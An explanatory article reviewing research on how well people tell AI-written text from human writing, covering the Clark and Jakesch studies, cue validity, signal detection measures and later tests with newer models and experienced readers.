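# Flawed human heuristics for spotting AI-written language

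## The 2021 finding and how such studies measure judgement

AI systems can write news stories, essays and dating profiles that many people think a person wrote. Since about 2019, researchers have tested how well readers can tell AI-written text from human-written text. Lay readers, who have little experience of such systems, have mostly done about as well as if they had guessed. The texts may carry no sign of where they came from, in which case reading more carefully wouldn't help, or the signs may be there and readers attend to the wrong things. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) framed the question this way in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, which studied self-presentations, the short self-descriptions that people post on dating, hosting and freelancing sites. If readers are attending to the wrong things, teaching might help them, but anyone who learns what readers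 look for can also add it to AI-written text.

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far, and produces text by picking one word at a time according to those probabilities. The early studies used two OpenAI models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), both now long out of date. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Exploring Transformers in Natural Language Generation* (2021).

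A reader's decision whether a person or an AI system produced a text is a source judgement. Researchers also call it detection.

### What Clark and colleagues found

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person read five texts, giving 3,900 judgements. The texts were stories beginning "Once upon a time", local news articles or recipes. Each reader saw only one kind, with human texts mixed in with the output of one of the two models. The researchers cut every text off shortly after its hundredth word. Readers answered on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and the researchers then grouped the four answers into two.

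Human and machine texts were equally likely, so the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, was 50%. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3. The drop was steepest for stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers' confidence hardly changed, and with either model they chose one of the two "definitely" answers about half the time.

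Clark and colleagues sorted 150 explanations that readers in the GPT-3 groups gave for their judgements, and found that 47% of the points concerned form (spelling, style, tone) and 25% concerned content. The rest were beliefs about what machines can and cannot do. Readers drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Some took spelling and grammar errors as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine, and they split over formality and clarity in the same way. Opposite features could also lead to the same verdict. One reader decided that a person had written a text because it lacked an Oxford comma, the comma before "and" in a list, and "A computer would know better." Another saw correct grammar and punctuation and also decided on a person, because "No bot could write this". When GPT-3 produced a story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, one reader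 thought a machine would not understand this longing for home.

These explanations may not be reliable. Agreement between readers was close to zero, so they were not all using the same rules. Some may have guessed and then come up with a reason because the form required one.

The researchers also tried to teach the task to 1,170 new participants, using three short trainings. One was a page of advice to watch for repetition and factual slips and not to trust grammar or style. Another gave three practice texts with the answers explained. The last gave three pairs, each with a human text and a machine text that began from the same prompt. Accuracy on GPT-3 was 52% after the advice, 55% after the practice texts and 53% after the pairs. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

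After the practice texts, the share of points about content doubled to 50%, and readers became more willing to call a text machine-made. Their accuracy barely rose even though they were attending to more promising features, which suggests that misplaced attention doesn't fully explain their errors. However, they had trained on only three examples, and it is hard to find a contradiction in a text of a hundred words.

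### Cues, heuristics and cue validity

A cue is a feature of a text that a reader takes as a sign of its source, such as a spelling error or the word "I". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that links a cue to a source, such as "family stories are human". Cue validity is how well a cue tracks the real source of the texts in a given study. The concept comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model separates a cue's validity from how a judge uses it. Laubrock (2026) applies the model to human-or-AI judgements in *Represented but misread* and concludes that a judge can fail because valid cues are missing, or because the judge ignores or misinterprets them.

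The second kind of failure can make a reader less accurate than chance. In an invented example, 20 of 50 human texts and 10 of 50 AI texts contain a spelling error, so two thirds of the texts with errors are human. A reader who believes that errors mean a machine will call those 30 texts AI and the other 70 human, and will get 40 out of 100 right. The opposite rule would get 60 right. If errors were equally common in both groups, either rule would get 50 right, and the cue would be useless.

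The output of GPT-2, an early model, contained valid cues. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared human readers with a program trained to classify texts. When GPT-2 could choose only among the 40 most likely words at each step, which keeps out the odd word choices that people notice, human accuracy was 64%. The program's was 88%, because the restriction made common words slightly too frequent. When GPT-2 could choose from its whole vocabulary, human accuracy rose to 71% and the program's fell to 79%.

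This complicates the choice between the two explanations. A text can contain many signs that a program can count but a person cannot see, so it is fair to call readers' heuristics flawed only when they miss a valid cue that ordinary readers could see. In the pilot study that Clark and colleagues ran with 22 crowdworkers and 11 graduate students, the most accurate judges looked at things like repetition and were less likely to mention style, which hints that such a cue exists.

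Research on lying has had the same debate. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical* concludes that the problem is mostly missing signals, because behaviour is too unreliable a sign of lying for anyone to use. The answer for AI text may be different.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

When half the texts are AI-generated, a reader who calls every text human scores 50%, and a reader who flips a coin scores the same on average. Telling these readers apart requires two more measures, which *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) defines for this task. The true positive rate is the share of AI texts that the reader calls AI, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that the reader calls AI.

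| Reader | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy if 50 of 100 texts are AI | Accuracy if 10 of 100 texts are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything human | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Skilled | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The last column is worrying because, when AI texts are rare, a reader who never suspects AI looks as good as a skilled one.

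The readers in the Clark study fell between the first two rows. On recipes they caught 34% of GPT-3's texts, and since their accuracy was 50%, they must have flagged roughly the same share of the human recipes. They could not tell the sources apart, and they also leaned towards answering "human", which they did about two thirds of the time. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures these separately, as sensitivity and as bias, the lean towards one answer. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate), where z turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. It is zero whenever the two rates are equal, however high or low.

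### Design choices that move the result

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices but did not average their results, because their designs, participants and measures differed too much. Several of those differences can change a score by more than the effects being studied.

Studies differ in whether readers see a single text or a pair. Readers shown a pair know that exactly one text is human and need only decide which seems more so, while readers shown a single text must also decide how human it must seem before they call it human. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, recorded 57% accuracy on single texts and 78% on pairs of social media comments. The materials also differed, so pairing may not explain the whole 21-point gap. Average sensitivity on the single texts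 was 0.40, and on the textbook model an unbiased reader with that sensitivity would get about 58% on single texts and only about 61% on pairs. The comments were probably easier to judge, or else seeing two answers to the same prompt helps in ways the model leaves out.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also found that single texts were harder to judge than pairs in Arabic and Russian, though the two conditions again used different kinds of text. They also tested sets of three texts, of which one was human, and pairs in which both texts, either or neither could be human. Neither design lowered accuracy in the cases they tried.

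Longer texts can make AI writing easier to spot, but only if they contain more cues that readers can use. Ippolito and colleagues showed people a fragment of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept doubling it up to a limit of 192, and accuracy rose as the text grew. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners (2020)*, the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, reports 52% accuracy both on news articles of about 200 words and on those of about 500.

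The arithmetic above depends on the share of AI texts and on what readers know about that share. People who know that half the texts are AI-generated can adjust their answers to match. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns? (2026)* did not tell its reader the ratio or that each human text was paired with an AI text. Whether people expect AI at all may matter more. Ramos cites a conversation study with only 21 participants, in which accuracy was 85% among those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% among those who did not.

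Studies also differ in how they score undecided readers. OpenAI's researchers left "I don't know" answers out of their accuracy figure, while Jakesch and colleagues counted "not sure" as suspicion of AI. This choice can decide the result. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters judged 30 human texts and called 13 of them AI, 5 human and 12 a mixture. The false positive rate is 72% if the mixtures are left out, 43% if they count as correct and 83% if they count as wrong.

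Accuracy depends heavily on who the readers are. From here on, "experienced reader" means someone who often uses language models for writing or studies their output. Russell and colleagues found such people far more accurate than lay readers. Even brief practice may help. The crowdworkers in the Ippolito study scored about 50% on the longest passages, while students who had first gone through ten examples as a group scored over 70%. The students may have differed from the crowdworkers in other ways, including how carefully they read.

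Finally, the choice of AI texts can affect the results a good deal. If researchers pick the most convincing ones, they measure the model at its best, and readers seem worse at spotting AI text than they would with typical output. OpenAI's team had a program select the articles to rule this out. When Jakesch and colleagues chose AI texts that software predicted people would find human, readers judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI texts.

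### Source, credibility, truth and persuasion

The article that fooled the most readers in OpenAI's experiment was about the United Methodist Church. GPT-3 wrote its two paragraphs from the headline "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split" and a subtitle. Readers correctly identified the article as machine-written only 12% of the time.

That number measures only source judgement, not credibility, truth or persuasion. Credibility is how believable a reader finds the story, regardless of who or what wrote it. Truth is whether the story matches the facts, and this one wrongly describes a group leaving the church in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren, which merged with the Methodists that year. Persuasion is a change in what the reader thinks, for instance about the church or same-sex marriage, after reading the story.

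Any of these can occur without the others. A reader might know that GPT-3 wrote the article and still believe that the Methodists are splitting. Another might think a journalist wrote it and believe every word, yet not change a single opinion. The article contradicts itself. In the subtitle, opponents of gay marriage are founding a new denomination, but in the text, the people who voted against the restrictions on gay clergy plan to leave. A careful reader could have noticed this, but it would have been weak evidence about the source, since human reporters make such mistakes too.

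Studies therefore need to ask about each separately. Sarah Kreps, Miles McCain and Miles Brundage showed people news stories by GPT-2 mainly to study credibility, so their results do not measure the same ability as the 49.9% in the Clark study. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content (2025)* separately measured source judgement and how well people received a post, and human posts were received better whether they were real or fake. Beliefs about the source can matter even when they are wrong. Participants in the study by Chein and colleagues were more willing to share texts they thought a person had written, and they were about as willing to share AI texts they had mistaken for human as human texts they had correctly identified.

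## Six experiments on AI-generated self-presentations

Clark and colleagues had to rely largely on readers' accounts of their own reasoning. Jakesch and colleagues also compared the features that made readers suspicious with the features that AI texts actually had. In six experiments, they asked 4,600 people in the United States to judge 7,600 self-presentations ("profiles").

### Profiles, models and readers

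Each of the three main experiments used profiles from a different website: Airbnb, where hosts describe themselves to guests; the dating site OkCupid; and Guru, where companies hire freelancers. The researchers collected tens of thousands of real profiles from each site and fine-tuned a language model on them, meaning they trained it further until its output resembled those profiles. For Airbnb, they fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 28,890 profiles of 30 to 60 words. For the other two sites, they used a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, less than a tenth the size of the full model, and showed readers somewhat longer profiles.

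Some errors remained after fine-tuning. In one GPT-2 profile, a host in Vermont loves the snow "that we get to ski during the summer".

The researchers told participants that some users had written their own profiles and that an AI system had generated the others. Each participant rated 16 Airbnb profiles or 12 from one of the other sites, half of them AI-generated, on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The researchers then reduced the five answers to two, grouping "not sure" with the two AI answers. On that scoring, participants judged 53.8% of the profiles human. They spent a median of 14 seconds on each profile.

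### Accuracy near chance, with a little agreement

Readers were right 51.7% of the time overall. With more than 50,000 judgements, this is probably a real difference from 50%, but too small to help anyone choose a host or a date. Without extra help or pay, readers' accuracy was 52.2% on Airbnb profiles, 51.4% on OkCupid profiles and 50.3% on Guru profiles.

Half of the OkCupid readers could earn a $3 bonus, on top of a $1.40 fee, by getting at least 9 of the 12 profiles right. Their accuracy was 51.6%. Someone who guessed would win the bonus about 7% of the time, so it may not have made people try much harder. Half of the Guru readers learned after every rating whether they had been right, and their accuracy was 51.2%. Twelve answers gave them little practice, and *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), which used Czech texts, reached a more hopeful conclusion about feedback.

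No group of readers did much better than the others. People over 50 scored 53% and younger people 51%, and those who reported more technical knowledge did no better than the rest.

But the readers agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, so they were not answering at random. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is (P − E) / (1 − E). P is the share of pairs of readers who gave the same answer about the same profile, and E is the share expected if everyone answered at random with the same overall balance of answers. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, and here it was 0.07. Given the 53.8% to 46.2% split, two random answers would match about 50% of the time, so two readers of the same profile agreed about 54% of the time.

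A kappa of 0.07 is very weak agreement, but it would have allowed much better accuracy. If all of the agreement had come from readers suspecting AI profiles more often than human ones, their accuracy would have been about 63%. Jakesch and colleagues gave a range of 62% to 66% in a June 2022 preprint but left it out of the published paper. Readers actually scored 51.7%, so most of their agreement was unrelated to whether a person or an AI wrote the profile. The researchers concluded that readers shared flawed heuristics. This seems right, but kappa can't show which heuristics they shared or that those heuristics did any harm.

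### From stated reasons to measured cues

Halfway through the task, the researchers asked participants to explain one of their judgements. In a sample of these explanations, 40% concerned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. Many participants took details about family and life experience as signs of a person, and some interpreted warmth or the word "I" the same way. As in the Clark study, participants disagreed about errors. They cited errors as a sign of AI in 7% of the explanations and as a sign of a person in 5%.

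People are often wrong about what sways them. For example, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, found that people say they judge liars by eye contact, yet eye contact was only weakly correlated with whom they judged to be lying (−0.15).

The researchers therefore used the explanations only as a starting point, and measured about 180 features of the profiles themselves. They used software to measure most of the features, such as word length, contractions and the number of words about family. Software measures three of the features badly, so the researchers recruited a separate group of 1,300 crowdworkers to label those. Each crowdworker read 12 profiles and marked those that seemed nonsensical, seemed repetitive or had grammatical issues. Two or three crowdworkers labelled each profile, and they were not asked to decide who had written it.

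The researchers used a selection procedure to cut the list to 15 features. They then fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate how each feature relates to a yes-or-no outcome while holding the other features fixed. Both used the same features, one to predict whether a reader would suspect AI and the other to predict whether AI had generated the profile. A heuristic works if its feature raises the predicted probability in both regressions or lowers it in both.

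The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and 75% gives odds of 3. An odds ratio is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds. A feature with a ratio above 1 is associated with AI, one with a ratio below 1 is associated with a human author, and one with a ratio of 1 is associated with neither.

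| Feature | Odds ratio: reader suspects AI | Odds ratio: AI generated it | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.083 | 1.470 | Valid |
| Nonsense | 1.105 | 1.233 | Valid |
| Grammatical issues | 1.048 | 0.851 | Misleading |
| Contractions | 0.947 | 1.134 | Misleading |
| First-person pronouns | 0.925 | 0.992 | Uninformative |
| Family words | 0.910 | 1.014 | Uninformative |

These ratios make sense only if each is for a difference of one standard deviation, a typical amount by which profiles differ on a feature. Word count, for example, has a ratio of 0.904 in the first regression. If that applied to every additional word, readers' odds of suspecting a 90-word profile would be over 400 times lower than their odds of suspecting a 30-word one. Jakesch and colleagues instead describe the ratios as though they compared profiles that have a feature with profiles that lack it, writing,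 for instance, that profiles with grammatical issues were 15% less likely to be AI-generated.

On that reading, if a profile has a 50% chance of being AI-generated and a 50% chance of arousing suspicion, both odds are 1. With one standard deviation more grammatical issues, the odds of suspicion rise to 1.048, which is a probability of 51% (1.048 divided by 2.048), and the odds that AI generated the profile fall to 0.851, or 46%. So the "15%" is a fall in the odds, and the probability falls by 4 percentage points. A profile where every labeller saw a grammatical issue is about 3.6 standard deviations from one where no labeller did. If the model holds over that distance, suspicion rises to about 54%, while the probability that AI generated the profile falls to about 36%.

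### Misleading and uninformative cues

Grammatical errors were, if anything, a sign of a human writer. Labellers marked grammatical issues in 19.6% of their readings of human profiles and 14.8% of their readings of AI profiles. Some readers took errors as a sign of a human, but others took them as a sign of AI. These judgments partly cancelled out, leaving a ratio of 1.048 towards AI.

First-person pronouns, by contrast, were about equally common in human and AI profiles, so the only useful advice is to ignore them. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 1.12, so a small relation in either direction remains possible.) Yet readers seem to have relied on them more than on any other feature the researchers list. First-person words had the strongest simple correlation with readers' judgements, at −0.21, but their correlation with the real source was 0.03.

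Accounts of the study often miss this difference. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), an article from the institute where Hancock is a faculty member, groups correct grammar, first-person pronouns and conversational language together as features that readers wrongly took as signs of human writing. Only the pronouns were uninformative. Correct grammar was more typical of AI, and conversational words were slightly more common in human profiles, so readers were right to associate them with human writing.

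The models wrote more plainly than people did, but readers seem to have expected a machine to sound bookish. AI profiles contained more contractions, fewer long words (an odds ratio of 0.783) and fewer rare word pairs (0.666), yet readers took long words and rare pairs as signs of AI. The plainness probably came partly from the researchers' generation settings, which favoured likely words, much like the restriction that Ippolito and colleagues had studied.

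The pattern is different in lie detection. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* compared the cues that make people seem deceptive with the cues that actually accompany lying, and the two sets correlated at 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. People mostly used the right cues, but those cues were weak. In the profile study, a similar correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of odds ratios for the 15 features is close to zero. The comparison is rough because it uses only 15 selected features, but it suggests that readers of AI text rely on the wrong cues, which lie-catchers mostly don't do.

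### Selecting profiles that seem human

If readers share heuristics, those heuristics should predict their judgements. The regression predicted individual judgements with 57.6% accuracy on profiles that were not used to fit it, and a small version of GPT-2 trained for the same task was 58.1% accurate. Both were only a few percentage points better than always predicting "human", which would be right about 54% of the time.

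Even so, this was enough to manipulate readers. For three validation experiments, the researchers generated a large number of new profiles, used these programs to score how human each would seem, and kept the top fifth. They drew 100 of those for each website and showed them to new readers alongside 100 ordinary AI profiles and 100 real ones. Readers judged the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, well above the rate for ordinary AI profiles and the 51.7% for real ones. On the freelancing site, the rate for selected profiles was 71%. One of these begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two" and then mentions Iowa and a love of telling stories, but contains very little about what work the writer could do for a client.

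A reader who saw equal numbers of selected AI profiles and real ones would be right about 34% of the time on the AI profiles and 52% on the real ones, or 43% overall, which is worse than chance. As Laubrock points out, a general lean towards answering "human" can't produce such a result. Readers must be relying on cues that make the selected AI profiles seem more human than the real ones, and the researchers had selected the AI profiles to have this effect.

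Jakesch and colleagues describe the selected profiles as "more human than human". The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the top fifth of the AI profiles against a random sample of human ones. If the researchers had also kept only the top fifth of the human profiles, those would presumably have seemed more human too. The experiments also can't show which features made the selected profiles seem more human. Only the OkCupid experiment relied on the regression alone, and the GPT-2 program used in the other two may have picked up on features outside the list of 15.

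Neither point matters much to someone who wants to deceive. They don't need a better language model, because they can generate five profiles and discard four. This worry is why the researchers propose that AI systems should write with a recognisable "accent".

### Did bad cues bring accuracy down to chance?

According to the paper, valid cues were present, but readers did no better than chance, partly because they relied on misleading heuristics.

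Their main evidence is a simple rule that classifies a profile as AI-generated if at least a third of its labellers marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers. Since the labellers were ordinary crowdworkers, this is good evidence that the profiles contained signs people could see, so a lack of signs can't fully explain the readers' low accuracy, at least for these models.

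The seven-point gap makes readers look worse than they were, because the rule pools the answers of two or three people, while each reader worked alone. A single labeller called 13.6% of AI profiles and 9.6% of human ones nonsensical, and 12.7% and 7.1% repetitive. With one person's marks, the same rule would be right about 55% of the time at best, which cuts the gap to about three points. The labellers also had an easier task, because they were asked about repetition, while readers had to think of looking for it.

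The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the misleading cues could have lowered readers' accuracy. AI profiles scored about 0.17 standard deviations lower than human ones on grammatical issues, and each standard deviation added about 1.2 points of suspicion. The heuristic therefore made readers about 0.2 points less suspicious of AI profiles than of human ones, which lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points when half the profiles are AI-generated. Including the same estimates for rare word pairs, long words and contractions brings the total loss to about half a percentage point. Without these four heuristics, readers would have scored about 52%.

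The measured misleading cues therefore did little to bring accuracy down to chance. Readers' limited use of the good cues was a larger problem. An increase of one standard deviation in repetition raised the odds that a profile was AI-generated by 47%, but it raised the odds that readers suspected AI by only 8%. The uninformative cues may be part of the reason. A reader who decides that a profile is human as soon as it mentions a wife and son may never notice that two of its sentences say the same thing. The regressions can't test this idea, but if it is right, pronouns and family stories reduced accuracy more than grammar did, even though they gave no indication of whether a profile was AI-generated.

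A direct test would tell readers which cues to use and then ask them whether a person or an AI wrote each text. The Clark study came close by giving readers a page of advice to look for repetition and distrust grammar, but their accuracy on GPT-3 was still only 52%. Those texts were longer than the self-presentations and of different kinds, but the result suggests that dropping bad heuristics is not enough to make readers good at spotting AI-written text.

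Scoring "not sure" as "AI" could also have hidden some ability to tell the profiles apart. If undecided readers had no idea either way, their answers would pull average accuracy towards 50%. The effect is probably small. If a fifth of all answers had been "not sure", accuracy on the rest would have been about 52.1%, and the researchers got similar results with the full five-point scale.

### How far the findings generalise

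Jakesch and colleagues limit their results to the language models of the time and the heuristics people then held, and they expect technology and culture to change both. But they doubt that human intuition will come to match the features of AI text on its own, whether with later models or in other cultures.

The researchers' own data show that cues can change quickly. Nonsense distinguished AI profiles mainly on Airbnb, where the researchers used the older GPT-2, whereas the difference in grammatical issues was largest on the two sites where they used GPT-3. A reader who had learned to spot GPT-2 by its nonsense would have found that cue less useful with GPT-3.

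There is some evidence that people apply these heuristics to other kinds of text too. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) reports similar mistakes about grammar among people judging advice on diabetes. The results for pronouns and family words may not carry over as easily. People talk about themselves in profiles, so a model fine-tuned on profiles will often use "I" and mention spouses and children. The first person is less common in news stories and essays, so the same words could be a better or worse cue there.

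## Tests with newer models and experienced readers

Studies since the profile experiments have used ChatGPT-era models, which make few grammatical mistakes, and some have sought out readers who handle AI text every day. Lay readers still do only slightly better than chance and still rely on bad cues. Some experienced readers do far better, but how much better depends on the model and the kind of text.

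### Lay readers

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them AI-generated. Of the 7,943 judgements left after quality checks, about 59% were correct, compared with 52% on profiles. Readers leaned slightly towards answering "human" and hardly improved as they judged more texts. Factual and highly structured texts were easier to classify, and accuracy also depended on which model had produced the text. Readers could tick descriptions of what they had noticed. Those who ticked monotony or a lack of coherence were more likely to answer "AI", but the descriptions were barely related to accuracy.

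Other results are no better than chance. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites work by Richter and Larsson in which people recognised 67% of human texts but, in the worst case, only 32% of AI texts. In that case, readers called about a third of both the human and the AI texts AI-written, much as readers in the Clark study did with recipes.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, also report that readers cannot identify AI-written news, but this is weak evidence because about 98% of their items were AI-generated. Their counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports 2,318 judgements, but 1,054 participants making at least five each would have made at least 5,270.

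### What feedback corrected

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* tested 254 Czech speakers, mostly students and recent graduates, on 17 pairs of short passages. The researchers took texts from many genres, had GPT-4o continue each one, and showed readers a piece of the AI continuation next to a piece of the real one. They randomly assigned readers to two groups. One learned after every pair whether the answer was right, and the other learned its results only at the end.

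Accuracy was 55.4% without feedback and 65.1% with it. Under the textbook model described earlier, these figures would correspond to about 54% and 61% on single texts. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group didn't improve.

Both groups were equally confident on average, but confidence was justified only among readers who received feedback. Readers without feedback were less accurate the more confident they were, and they were right less than half the time when they chose the highest confidence level. A few were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a rule that was backwards.

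One such rule was that the passage that was easier to read was the human one. Readers tended to follow it, but they found GPT-4o's passage easier in about 70% of pairs. Always following the rule would therefore have given the right answer for about 30% of pairs, and always doing the opposite about 70%, which is better than either group's average. Feedback weakened the habit without removing it. In the group without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher when the human passage seemed easier, compared with 3.4 times higher in the group with feedback.

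Readers without feedback also expected AI text to resemble administrative or scientific prose. This expectation made them more accurate when GPT-4o's passage was stiffer than the human one and less accurate otherwise. Readers of the profiles had made a similar mistake by taking long and rare words as signs of AI.

Jakesch and colleagues gave feedback too, and it didn't help their readers. The most likely reason is that there was less to learn from the profiles. A rule that is right 70% of the time has about a 96% chance of being right on more than half of 17 pairs, so a reader who tries it will probably notice that it works. For one person judging the profiles, the rule based on nonsense and repetition was right about 55% of the time at best. It had only about a 53% chance of being right on more than half of 12 profiles, so a reader could have found the best available rule and dropped it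 after a few unlucky answers.

Readers also learn better from pairs than from single texts. Both passages continued the same original, so readers could compare the two sources on similar material. GPT-4o's text may also have been easier to learn from, because the researchers had not fine-tuned the model on the texts it was imitating and had set it to choose the most likely word at every step. In one of its passages, for example, a mushroom expert begins four sentences in a row with "I love".

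### Readers who work with AI text

People who use AI for writing get feedback on what its text looks like, since they know which text came from the model. Russell and colleagues first tested five freelancers on 60 non-fiction articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one, but the freelancers read the articles one at a time and did not know they were paired. Four of the five used language models only for tasks other than writing, or not at all. These four caught 57% of the AI articles and mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5.

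The fifth reader, who edited AI-generated text every day, made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. On the same 60 articles, these five experienced readers caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human-written ones.

The five frequent users were recruited to resemble a top performer, so their results are weak evidence about the average frequent user. But effort and longer texts can't easily explain the gap between them and the non-users, who read the same articles for the same pay and also had to write a paragraph explaining each answer. The gap wasn't luck either, because the five went on to judge another 240 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the full 300.

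The vote's result overstates how accurate a single experienced reader is. Individually, the five averaged about 91%, still far above any result for lay readers. Voting helped because they looked for different things and seldom made the same mistakes. One noticed names (63% of GPT-4o's articles contained an Emily or a Sarah), another considered whether the quotations sounded like speech, and another looked at how the article flowed.

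The table shows the share of AI articles that each reader caught in four of the five batches. The articles in the second-to-last column came from OpenAI's o1-pro, which had a guide to the signs these readers looked for and an instruction to avoid them.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | o1-pro with the guide | False positive rate, all 300 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
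| 2 | 97% | 80% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

Reader 3 took o1-pro's frequent contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, as readers of the profiles had done with contractions. Reader 3's explanations for the two batches before o1-pro had not mentioned formality, and the flawed heuristic did no harm until a model wrote informally.

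Reader 2 relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, but Claude overuses different ones. On the Claude batch, this reader missed a fifth of the AI articles and mislabeled 30% of the human ones as AI-written.

The experienced readers and the non-users sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Non-users thought correct grammar was a sign of a person, but the experienced readers knew that people make more small errors than AI does. The experienced readers also knew which particular words to suspect, such as "testament" and "crucial", while non-users suspected any fancy or uncommon word. Experienced readers noticed, too, that human journalists repeatedly write "says" where AI text tends to use "notes" or "explains".

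These cues sometimes misled the experienced readers. When they mistook human writing for AI writing, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the writer had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

### Where experience stops helping

Wang and colleagues tested 19 specialists who research or work with language models, each in their native language. The specialists distinguished human from AI text with an average accuracy of 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. In most tests they compared a human text with an AI text, and under the standard signal detection model, the same ability would give about 79% accuracy on single texts. They found that the human texts had more exact names, dates and numbers, reflected local culture more, and varied more in length and structure.

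But the specialist who judged tweets in Arabic dialects scored 50.1%, and the one who judged Vietnamese Wikipedia text scored 50.7%. Tweets are very short, and the researchers suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because they have trained on so much of it. Accuracy on Vietnamese news was 80%, so the language alone doesn't explain the low Wikipedia score. On tweets from the Gulf, the Arabic specialist recognised 81% of the human ones but only 29% of the AI ones, which suggests that the specialist strongly favoured answering "human" and couldn't tell them apart. Each of these scores, like many others in the study, comes from one person, so a low score could mean either that the text was hard to judge or that the reader was bad at judging it.

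Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to be enough to make someone good at spotting its writing. In the Czech study, people who used language models more often did no better than the rest. That seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but the Czech researchers asked only how often people used the models. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day has had much less practice with its prose than someone who edits its drafts for a living.

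Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough either. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance on abstracts from their own field. Ramos's review reports that surgeons classified 54% of manuscripts correctly, and that university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones.

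Accuracy in that review runs from 28% to 100%, but both extremes come from very small groups, one of 20 language instructors judging translations into Arabic and one of two poets judging poetry. Of the 24 estimates for text, Ramos found only two clearly above 50%. This count is strict because he based the margins of error on the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each had judged. Two people who identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy therefore don't count as clearly better than chance. The method is reasonable for estimating how well people in general would do, but it can't identify a few very good readers like those Russell and colleagues found.

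### Models released in 2026

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro all date from 2024. There appears to be no published test in which people judged original prose known to come from a model released in 2026. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes research in which readers struggled to tell AI-written short stories from human ones, but those stories may well have come from older models.

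The nearest substitute is a test of translations. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, translate the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels into English. Fifteen avid readers each compared the AI version with the published human translation for two of the books, reading about 30 pages of each. They identified the AI version in 17 of 30 comparisons. With so few comparisons, their true accuracy could be between about 37% and 75%. Translation may also be an unusually hard test, because a human novelist supplied the plot and characters in both versions, so readers can't identify the AI by its lack of ideas.

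In 28 of the 30 comparisons, the readers decided that the translation they preferred was the human one. They would have been right 19 times if they had always done this. In the other two comparisons, they preferred the human translation but took it for AI. One reader thought em dashes were a sign of AI, and the other attributed French sentence structure in a translation from French to a machine.

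In ten comparisons, readers cited what the researchers call folk theories, such as the belief that em dashes are a sign of AI or that AI avoids swearing. They were right in five. *StoryScope* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes, which made them a poor clue.

Readers who assume the better text is human are using much the same heuristic that misled the Czech readers, who assumed the more readable text was human. The heuristic helped slightly with the novels only because most readers preferred the human translations, and it will fail wherever readers come to prefer the AI's writing.

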